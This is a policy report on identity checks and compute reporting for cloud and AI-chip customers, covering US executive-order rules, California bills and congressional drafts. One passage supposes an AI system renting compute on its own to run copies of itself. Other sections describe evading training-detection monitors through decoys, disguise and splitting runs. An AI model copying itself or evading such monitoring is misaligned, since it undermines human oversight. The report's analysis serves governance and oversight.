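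The Danish figures are not evidence of successful tracing either. Most of the people who lost their domain names had never proved who they were, so the registry excluded them without learning their identities. DIFO does not report that its records led the police to any counterfeiter. A strict rule for cloud providers could also produce detailed records mostly about honest customers, because the people who stayed away would leave little information behind.

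When an account is hijacked, the customer's file can still help by leading investigators to the victim, who may have logs showing where the intruder connected from. When the customer is a company like Funnull, the file leads to the intermediary. The Treasury identified Funnull and its administrator without a US rule on identifying cloud customers, so investigators can sometimes get that far with ordinary business records. A rule would be more useful where the provider would otherwise have kept no reliable details.

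To measure how often a verified identity record would have led to the attacker, researchers would need a sample of attacks launched from rented servers and would have to determine whether each account was in a true, false, borrowed or hijacked name. Cloud companies and police forces have much of the necessary data but do not appear to have published such a study.

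## A proposal to check customers of large AI compute

Few customers can rent thousands of AI chips at once, so providers could check each of them far more thoroughly than they could check everyone who rents a server. In October 2023 Egan and Heim, researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed that the US government require such checks. Their scheme would cover anyone, American or foreign, who rents enough compute to train one of the most advanced AI models. It would leave out the small accounts that are enough for most hackers.

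Egan and Heim were concerned that US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them, and that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, whichever country the developer came from. They opposed a ban on renting to Chinese customers because it would cost American providers business and encourage China to build its own capacity. They wanted the government to find out who was using the chips and then block particular customers, such as those on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special export licences.

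The proposal focuses on compute providers partly because there are few of them. It cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which was enough at the time for a large training run. Only a minority of these held AI chips. Providers also measure each customer's use and can withdraw access, so a government can aim controls at the heaviest users, as GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out.

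### The four parts of the scheme

The scheme consists of a compute threshold, duties on providers, a government unit to supervise them and agreements with other countries.

Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly and might lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

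Providers can't always tell in advance how much compute a customer will use, so they would track each customer's total and issue warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $10^{26}$ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 AI order, and a customer rents a cluster that runs at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The customer reaches 50 percent after 58 days, 80 percent after 93 days and the threshold after 116 days. If the provider has not finished its checks by then, it must cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few such borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

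The provider would collect:

- the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members
- the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key staff and beneficial owners
- the purpose of the work, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the compute

It would verify these details, for example against government registers. The list is longer than the one in Commerce's 2024 proposal, which dropped identification numbers as too burdensome. The burden matters less with so few customers to check. Companies of this size have usually given their banks much of the same information.

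The provider would also report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include being on a sanctions list, unclear funding, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from such a country. Some of these signs are so broad that the government would probably receive many reports about harmless companies. For example, a director's current post at a Chinese university could count. Another possible sign is a request for much more compute than today's leading models need, which could alert officials to a sudden advance in AI even if the customer's documents were valid.

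Egan and Heim write that checking whether a customer is a real legal entity could also stop an AI system from renting compute on its own initiative, for example to run copies of itself.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could make spot checks, reward whistleblowers, fine providers and order them to suspend a customer. The unit would know less about the technology than the companies it supervised, so Egan and Heim wanted it to bring in outside experts to avoid depending on those companies. Microsoft had already called for customer checks of this kind. Its support suggested that some providers would cooperate, but it also gave a large provider early influence over the design.

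If only the United States acted, customers could move to providers elsewhere. Egan and Heim proposed starting with diplomacy, especially in Europe, which had about a quarter of the world's data centres, and in Japan. An international body could later set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries that refused to take part.

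### Roles beyond identity checks

Verifying a customer's identity does not show what the customer is doing with the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed four roles for providers: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. For example, a customer might say that it was training several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare this with the customer's pattern of use. If the two did not match, the provider could ask for an explanation, alert the regulator or restrict access.

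Some of the proposal would need new law. Heim and colleagues pointed out that no existing US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. They also wanted providers to check domestic developers, as a 2024 California bill would have required.

The paper sets out what a provider can observe and how easily a customer could disguise it:

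| Information | What it helps establish | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Type and size of the work | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
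| Activity inside each machine | Type and size of the work | Some providers do | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| Code and data | Details of the model | No | Not applicable |

Identity is among the easiest things for a customer to fake, and billing data is among the hardest. A large customer could therefore deceive a provider about who it is but could hardly hide how much compute it buys, so the provider would at least know which customers to examine more closely.

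### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours set an upper limit on the size of a training run, but the customer may instead be forecasting the weather or running a finished model (inference). Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and send little traffic outside. Six providers told them that companies often collect such data already. Earlier classifiers, programs that sort work into types, had reached 95 percent accuracy on research data, but the researchers warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

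Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later got better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine Nvidia chip models. They read nine built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught only 43 to 87 percent of disguised training when the person disguising it had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a method new to the current one.

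Even with the error rates in the main result, the classifier would raise many false alarms, because training is likely to be a small share of all jobs. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and 20 were training, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 others. Repeated readings of the same job might reduce the errors. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, so it is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest clusters.

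Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe that measured a single chip's power draw ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, the method distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for AI models that were not in the classifier's training data. An inspector could use such a probe without trusting the chip's own readings, which an operator can falsify. But the probe would have to be attached to the hardware, and the study measured only one chip, far fewer than a data centre contains.

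Power measurements can also mislead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on modelled power traces. All three misclassified five kinds of non-training work as training at least 97 percent of the time. One of the five was a decoy that imitated the rhythm of training. Two of the rules also missed real training in 41 and 53 percent of traces when the chips did not work in step. Results from such rules could justify asking a customer questions, but they are too weak to justify cutting the customer off automatically.

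### Confidentiality

Egan and Heim answer the confidentiality objection by relying on billing and contract details. Heim and colleagues also use technical data. They acknowledge that detailed readings from individual machines could expose something about a customer's data, and they want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect and why.

A provider today would have to read a customer's code or data to check finer details, such as whether a developer used a particular dataset. Heim and colleagues reject that and prefer confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip could confirm one fact about the work and keep the rest hidden. The method was not ready for routine use in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests similar hardware support for classifying work, so that a regulator could be more confident that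 a report came from the chips in question.

Customers abroad may worry more about the US government than about the provider. Heim and colleagues note that European privacy law protects people much more than companies, and that these customers are mostly companies. That only partly answers the concern, because the identity file would contain owners' dates of birth and home addresses. Heim and colleagues also suggest that US providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of the US government.

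### Splitting a run

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among several accounts or providers. According to Heim and colleagues, a single provider can detect this fairly easily because it can see all its own data centres. Detecting it across providers requires them to share information about their customers, which US competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on what the law allows. They also suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

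Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a training run among providers is impractical. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few companies have enough chips. The argument is weak for smaller increases, because a run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would need only two providers to stay under a threshold of $10^{26}$.

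*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to catch customers who split training into smaller jobs. Providers would flag any job that might be training and exceeds a much lower limit, about $10^{24}$ FLOP. They could report it to a central body under a code instead of the customer's name. That body would add up each customer's jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged data. A customer can add activity to disguise a job but can't remove the computation that training requires, so the total would still reveal it.

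The lower limit would require providers to identify and report many more customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. At two dollars per chip-hour, the example cluster from earlier in the report produces $10^{26}$ FLOP for about $56 million but $10^{24}$ FLOP for only about $560,000. The method also depends on knowing when several accounts belong to the same customer. A developer using ten shell companies would look like ten small customers unless the identity checks revealed the common owner. Seferis and Fist support their case with hypothetical scenarios and do not test it on real providers' data.

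Technical progress has made splitting easier. Computers that train one model together normally need very fast connections, but newer methods can cut the data they exchange by a factor of 500. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes start-ups that trained models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using chips on different continents. In one case the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Two years after proposing the scheme, Egan warned with Kryś and Sharma that work on customer checks and monitoring was "not progressing at an adequate pace" to deal with this risk.

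Seferis and Fist reply that even a 500-fold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data in a leading-edge run. They concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts almost independently. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, decentralized training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the largest scale, but these projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. For now, splitting is probably a bigger problem for catching runs near the threshold than for catching the largest ones.

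### Developers that own their data centres

The scheme relies on the provider being independent of its customer, but some of the most important developers do not rent compute from anyone. Google trains its models in its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the 350-megawatt Colossus site that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built in Memphis and planned to more than quadruple in size. Other developers have close financial ties to their cloud providers, as OpenAI does with Microsoft and Anthropic does with Amazon.

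Egan and Heim suggested counting a company's internal computing division as a provider, so that it would have to keep the same records. They thought this would probably need a new executive order. The customer's identity is hardly in doubt when it owns the provider, but there is no outside provider with a reason to report honestly. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a developer and its computing division may collude, and proposed inspections, whistleblower protection and rules to keep the two separate. They also mentioned a register of advanced chips, which would help a regulator find undeclared data centres.

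These measures amount to direct supervision of AI developers. They may be worthwhile, but they give up the main advantage of customer checks, which rely largely on an existing business relationship. The original scheme is much better suited to finding unknown or foreign customers who rent chips than to overseeing the companies that build the most advanced models in their own facilities.

### Efficient training and the growth of inference

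A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. Egan and Heim planned for this with regular reviews, but each time the government lowered the threshold, it would subject more customers to checks, including ordinary businesses. If it left the threshold unchanged to spare them, it would miss models as capable as those it once considered worth checking.

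Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers a question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute, because a model trained below the threshold might perform like one trained above it. Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their proposal, though they thought governments might want to oversee it later.

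A threshold on total chip-hours would also cover inference, but it would include companies that just have a popular product. Inference is also easier to split than training, because computers answering different people's questions do not need to exchange data. A customer could spread the work over many providers without the regular traffic that might reveal a divided training run.

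## The proposed duty to report foreign AI training

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large AI models. Commerce included this duty as section 7.308 of its January 2024 cloud proposal. The duty never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

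### What the order added to the cloud rule

The order treated American and foreign developers differently. Section 4.2(a) (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, security and safety tests. It also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. These duties were based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

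Foreign developers are harder for the US government to compel, so section 4.2(c) placed the duty on their cloud providers. Commerce had 90 days to propose rules requiring a report whenever a foreign person used an American provider to train a large model that might help carry out cyberattacks. The report had to at least identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. A foreign reseller had to send such reports to its American supplier, which would pass them to Commerce.

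Section 4.2(d) gave Commerce 180 days to propose a broader rule, under which foreign resellers would verify the identity of all their foreign customers, whether or not those customers trained AI. Commerce put both duties into one proposal, which it published 91 days after the order.

The foreign clause probably focuses on hacking because its legal basis was a cyber emergency, so it had to concern cyberattacks. Biden's letter to Congress, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presents sections 4.2(c) and (d) as further steps in that emergency, which also supports Executive Order 13984. The foreign clause also had no equivalent to the domestic rules' much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

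### When a provider would report

Under the rule text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. This is the export-control standard, so being aware of a high probability is enough. A transaction is covered if it "results or could result" in the training of such a model by or for a foreign person. The text gives four examples:

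- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's computers.
- An American company invests in a foreign developer, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model.
- An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign client and discovers midway that it will qualify.
- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client in a building that a third company owns. The company doing the training must report, not the owner of the building.

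The provider would have to file the report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. In the first example, the signature alone triggers the duty to report, so Commerce could hear of a training run before it starts. The provider would not have to wait for permission to proceed.

The report must include the customer's identity, contact and payment details and the log of IP addresses. It must give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the customer's training practices, including the main type of chip. It must also describe any security incident in the past four years that exposed the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or the source code, and how the customer protects the weights. In the preamble to its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions only the customer's details and the existence of the training run,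 and asks what else to require.

Providers exempt from the identity checks would still have to report foreign AI training, but they would not file the annual certification describing their tools for detecting training runs. Commerce could therefore know least about the detection tools of the large companies most likely to win exemptions.

### Reports from foreign resellers

Suppose a reseller in Singapore, supplied by a provider in Virginia, rents a large cluster to a foreign AI developer on 1 March and knows what the developer plans to train. The reseller must report to the provider by 16 March, and the provider must report to Commerce by 31 March.

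The deadlines conflict if the reseller finds out late, which Commerce presumably did not intend. If the reseller learns on 10 April that the model qualifies, it has until 25 April to tell the provider. But the provider's 30 days run from the transaction, so its deadline passed on 31 March.

A provider must make all reasonable efforts to ensure that its resellers comply. If it finds evidence that a reseller has not complied, it must notify the reseller and ask for written proof that the reseller has complied or fixed the problem. If later evidence shows the problem continues, the provider must suspend service until the reseller gives adequate assurances. The clause sets no deadline for the reseller's response, so a training run of a few months could finish before the reseller responds.

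### The two size tests

Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for a reportable model later. Until then, under section 4.2(c)(iii) of the order, a model was reportable if it required more than $10^{26}$ operations and was trained on a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

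To convert the first figure into chips, take one that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s during training. That is about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, at 16-bit precision. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the chip performs about $3.46 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so the run needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.46 \times 10^{19}} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days}.$$

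That is about 32,000 chips for 90 days, which would cost $139 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, with the chips running at 34 percent of peak speed. This looks too high, since about 38,000 would be enough if the peak is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

The duty would have applied only if both conditions were met, and many large training runs would not have met the second. At a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per chip, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, and it would complete $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days. A developer taking three months could use a third as many chips and stay well below the cluster threshold. The domestic rules listed the two tests separately, so an American developer would have had to report a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations regardless of the cluster used.

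| Training run | Total operations | Peak speed at one site (operations per second) | Reportable if foreign? | Reportable if American? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 33,000 chips, one site, 90 days | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{19}$ | No | Yes |
| 90,000 chips, one site, 90 days | $2.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{19}$ | No | Yes |
| 120,000 chips, split equally between two sites, 90 days | $3.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{19}$ | No | Yes |
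| 110,000 chips, one site, 20 days | $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | No | No |
| 110,000 chips, one site, 30 days | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the customer rents the whole cluster. If the customer rents 33,000 chips in a connected cluster of 150,000, the run is reportable only if "computing cluster" means the whole installation rather than the customer's share.

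The order also did not specify a number format for the peak speed. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit precision, so 50,000 chips might meet the cluster test if speed is measured at 8-bit. The run on 33,000 chips would still fall short.

### What a provider could know about a run

A provider could fill in part of the report from its own records, which show which chips it rented out and when the contract ends. It could also estimate the number of operations from billing data or, as Heim and colleagues suggest, more precisely from measurements such as the chips' instruction counts.

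The provider may not know whether the customer is training a model, and would have to ask or infer it from the pattern of use. Gargiulo found that training is especially easy to recognise in a chip's power use when the software updates the model's weights. This pattern could help the provider detect a false answer, but it would not show what the finished model could do.

The security questions are harder for providers to answer. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, objected that providers generally can't see whether a customer has suffered a break-in or how it protects its model weights. A provider could ask the customer but could do little to check the answers, and it would have to certify to Commerce that the report was true and complete.

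### A definition both wide and vague

Under the rule text, a reportable model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and is good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious security risk. A reportable model must also have capabilities that could aid cyberattacks, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up information or spreading disinformation.

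The proposal also says that a model is covered if it meets technical conditions that Commerce will publish, but it does not explicitly exclude other models. A cautious provider might therefore report models that fall below the published size but seem capable of helping a hacker.

Commerce received 522 comments on the whole proposal, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and this definition was a main subject. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) pointed out that any model able to write computer code might qualify, and that most of the latest language models could already write code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* that Commerce might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training an AI model.

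These warnings describe what could happen if Commerce set no sensible compute threshold. Commerce had said that the conditions might include one, and a threshold as high as $10^{26}$ would have exempted almost everybody, but companies could not plan around a threshold that had not been set. BSA also complained that Commerce could revise the conditions without a clear standard of risk. It preferred the $10^{26}$ threshold, though it conceded that this would catch some harmless uses and miss powerful smaller models.

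A model's capabilities are also a poor trigger for a report due within 15 days of signing a contract. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that capabilities can change over several rounds of training, and that developers may discover dangerous ones only through testing or after release. Even an honest customer might be unable to tell its provider when signing whether the model would qualify.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why Commerce wanted to monitor the training of AI models instead of their use. A hacker can download an existing model, as criminals had done with Meta's Llama 2, and never appear in a training report. Commerce had not explained how foreign training led to cyberattacks. The objection is strong if the aim is to catch hackers, but weaker if the government mainly wants early notice of powerful models being developed abroad. If early notice was the aim, Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted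 Commerce to say so.

### Conflict with privacy law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA argued that the proposed reports would contain information the law protects. SIIA (2024), another software trade association, added that an executive order or agency rule can't override a statute. The law does allow disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider might make consent a condition of renting a large cluster, but BSA did not think the law's exceptions covered these reports.

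BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own compute to the US government, so that the provider would only have to check that they had done so. Heim and colleagues had described a similar check, in which the provider withholds compute until it sees proof of notification. Self-reporting would avoid much of the privacy problem, and billing records would help the provider spot customers large enough to have to report. But Commerce would get less independent evidence, since the customer would write the report.

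In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations asked Commerce to limit the reporting duty to countries of concern and to consider it separately from the identity checks. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted Commerce to wait until allied countries had matching rules, because a developer in one of those countries might otherwise move to a non-American provider to keep its plans from the US government.

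### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce to write the AI reporting clause. It also ended the interim size test and the specific grant of presidential powers in section 4.2(e). Three days later, in Order 14179, Trump directed officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new AI policy.

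The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the cyber emergency and Executive Order 13984 remained in effect, but the order has no provision on AI training. Commerce could try to base a reporting duty on it by arguing that a model might later help hackers. That argument looks weak, because training a model is not itself an attack. A president could restore the missing authority with a new executive order, without going to Congress.

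The revocation in effect separated the two parts of the proposal, as the industry associations had asked. But the proposed identity checks remained, and CCIA had said in its letter that they would do little to stop hackers.

### The threshold and the models of 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute used to train AI models, finds that Grok-3 was the first model to exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Even without the revocation, the foreign clause would not have covered Grok-3, because xAI is an American company.

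Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, five times the threshold. At the chip speed assumed above, this would take about 14.5 million chip-days. A foreign customer could complete a run of that size in about 146 days on slightly fewer than 100,000 chips and fall outside the order's cluster test.

Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection covers only notable, publicly announced models whose compute can be estimated, and it does not show how many would come from foreign customers of American providers. Still, the threshold would now apply to a growing number of models, whereas no known model had reached it in 2023.

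Model size has also become a less reliable sign of ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Developers were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. Those experiments appear in a provider's billing records, but the order's test counted only the compute needed to train the model itself.

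## Bills on computing clusters and remote access

President Trump could end the federal AI reporting requirement on his own because it rested on an executive order, whereas a statute is harder to undo. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and Washington wrote several bills on renting out powerful computing resources, but no cloud company has yet had to verify a customer's identity under any of them.

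| Bill | Customers a provider would have to check | Enforcer | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Anyone using enough compute to train a very large model | State attorney general | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | None | State attorney general | Law |
| Gottheimer draft (Congress, January 2026) | All foreign customers | Commerce Department | Apparently never introduced |
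| Cloud Security Act (Congress, June 2026) | None | None, since reporting is voluntary | Sent to a House committee |
| Remote Access Security Act (Congress, 2025–26) | None directly, but Commerce could require licences | Commerce Department | Passed the House only |

### California's cluster clause

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would mainly have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. One clause covered the companies that rent computers to these developers, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a "know your customer" requirement.

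The clause treated American and foreign customers alike, so a provider would not have had to determine which customers were foreign, and a foreign customer would have gained nothing by posing as American.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed the duty to verify customers' identities on anyone outside government who operates a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that can train AI and that meets the speed and connection thresholds from President Biden's AI order ($10^{20}$ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second). Unlike the order, the bill did not require the machines to be in one data centre, so two neighbouring sites with a fast enough link might count as one cluster.

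California also applied the speed test to the operator's whole cluster rather than the part a customer rents. Biden's order left this point unclear. California could therefore treat two customers renting the same number of chips differently if their operators' clusters differed in size.

The check applied to customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model", even if they were not training anything, so it could have applied to a company running a popular chatbot. A covered model was one trained using more than $10^{26}$ operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. The term also included models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost above $10 million. The bill's definition of a developer counted such fine-tuning as initial training, so the check would probably also have applied to customers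 who used only enough compute for that fine-tuning.

The cost test would have exempted more training runs as computing became cheaper. On chips that sustain $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and cost two dollars an hour, a customer could perform $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations, nearly twice the threshold, before the cost reached $100 million. A state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

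The operator had to have written procedures for recording the customer's identity and business purpose. The procedures also had to cover payment details, email and telephone contacts, and a dated log of IP addresses, all of which Executive Order 13984 also lists.

The bill did not require the names of beneficial owners or specify what evidence of identity was sufficient. The operator had to validate the details only if the customer used that much compute repeatedly. These requirements were much weaker than those in Commerce's 2024 proposal, although a provider would normally learn more about a customer spending $100 million than the bill required. Operators could also let companies give corporate contact details instead of naming an individual, which protects employees' privacy but makes a front company easier to use.

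The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each later use on that scale. If so, the operator did not have to tell the state or wait for approval. It had to keep records for seven years, compared with two under the Commerce proposal, and give them to the attorney general on request. The clause's main practical effect would probably have been to help the attorney general find developers who were training large models without the required safety plan.

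The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not specify when the operator should do this or who could order it, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Developers had to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure, but the cluster clause did not require this of operators.

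An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 fine is trivial compared with a $100 million contract, so the threat of an injunction or of combined penalties for many violations would have deterred operators more.

### The case for the clause and the veto

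Most of the public argument over SB 1047 was about developers' duties rather than the clause on computing clusters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the bill already included a duty on compute suppliers in March 2024. The best argument for the duty is that it would have given the state a source of information other than the developer.

However, the provider would have had trouble confirming what a customer intended, and might have had trouble handing over the records. The Stored Communications Act, the federal privacy law that software associations cited against Commerce's reporting proposal, also restricts disclosure to state governments. SB 1047 gave way to federal law where they conflicted, so the attorney general might have needed a subpoena or court order for some customer records. The clause also was not limited to clusters in California,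 and it is doubtful that the state could have enforced it against a data centre in Texas with a customer in London.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that safety protocols were necessary but refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

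Newsom did not object to the cluster clause separately. His objection about size also applies to it, because a customer below the threshold would have escaped the check however dangerous its model was. But the objection is weaker here than against the rest of the bill, because a provider sees mostly how much compute a customer uses, while a developer can test what its model can do.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". It still uses $10^{26}$ operations to define the models it covers, but it drops the cluster clause. According to AGORA's *California SB 53*, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the state must set up a system for reporting serious incidents. The law also keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. California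 therefore relies mostly on what developers disclose about themselves, and SB 53 does not require cloud companies to ask customers whether they are training large models.

### Gottheimer's two texts

A draft bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, dated 11 January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The bill number is blank in the draft, and Gottheimer apparently never introduced it in that form.

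According to its title, the draft is meant to find out whether "specified foreign entities" are using US data centres to train AI models. The term comes from tax law and includes companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But the operative clauses never mention AI training and set no compute threshold, so they would apply to a foreign student renting a five-dollar server as well as to a Chinese AI company renting thousands of chips.

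If a user of the service was associated with one of these foreign entities, the provider would have to send its verification to US intelligence agencies and CISA. This goes further than Commerce's 2024 proposal, which would leave customer files with the provider until investigators asked for them.

Commerce would also have to work with those agencies to determine whether such customers were using the service for malicious cyber activity, and would have to ban any it found doing so. The intelligence agencies would have a record of a Chinese company that only trained a model, but the company could keep using the chips.

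The draft leaves Commerce to decide what counts as a foreign customer and what evidence a provider must see. It doesn't mention resellers. It also sets no penalty, so it is unclear what Commerce could do to a provider that ignored the rules. Its reporting requirement is more useful. For five years, Commerce would tell Congress what share of IaaS customers were specified foreign entities and what share of those had malicious intent. Nobody has published such figures, though Commerce would have had trouble measuring intent.

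Such a check might reveal Chinese use of US data centres, which researchers have tried to estimate. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips is through US data centres. The researchers attribute most of it to ByteDance, the Chinese firm that created TikTok. They estimate that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips from US cloud companies, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

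ByteDance's suppliers already know who it is, so verifying its identity would tell them little. The draft's addition would be the report to the intelligence agencies. Providers might learn more by checking smaller customers, especially any that Chinese companies secretly own, but only if Commerce required them to look into ownership.

On 30 June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a much milder bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. It would amend the Stored Communications Act to let cloud companies report to Commerce any suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Companies could do so "voluntarily", according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

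Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that the Cloud Security Act "will require" companies to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users". That description fits the January draft but not the Act, whose official title is about "exceptions for notifications" and which a provider could satisfy by doing nothing.

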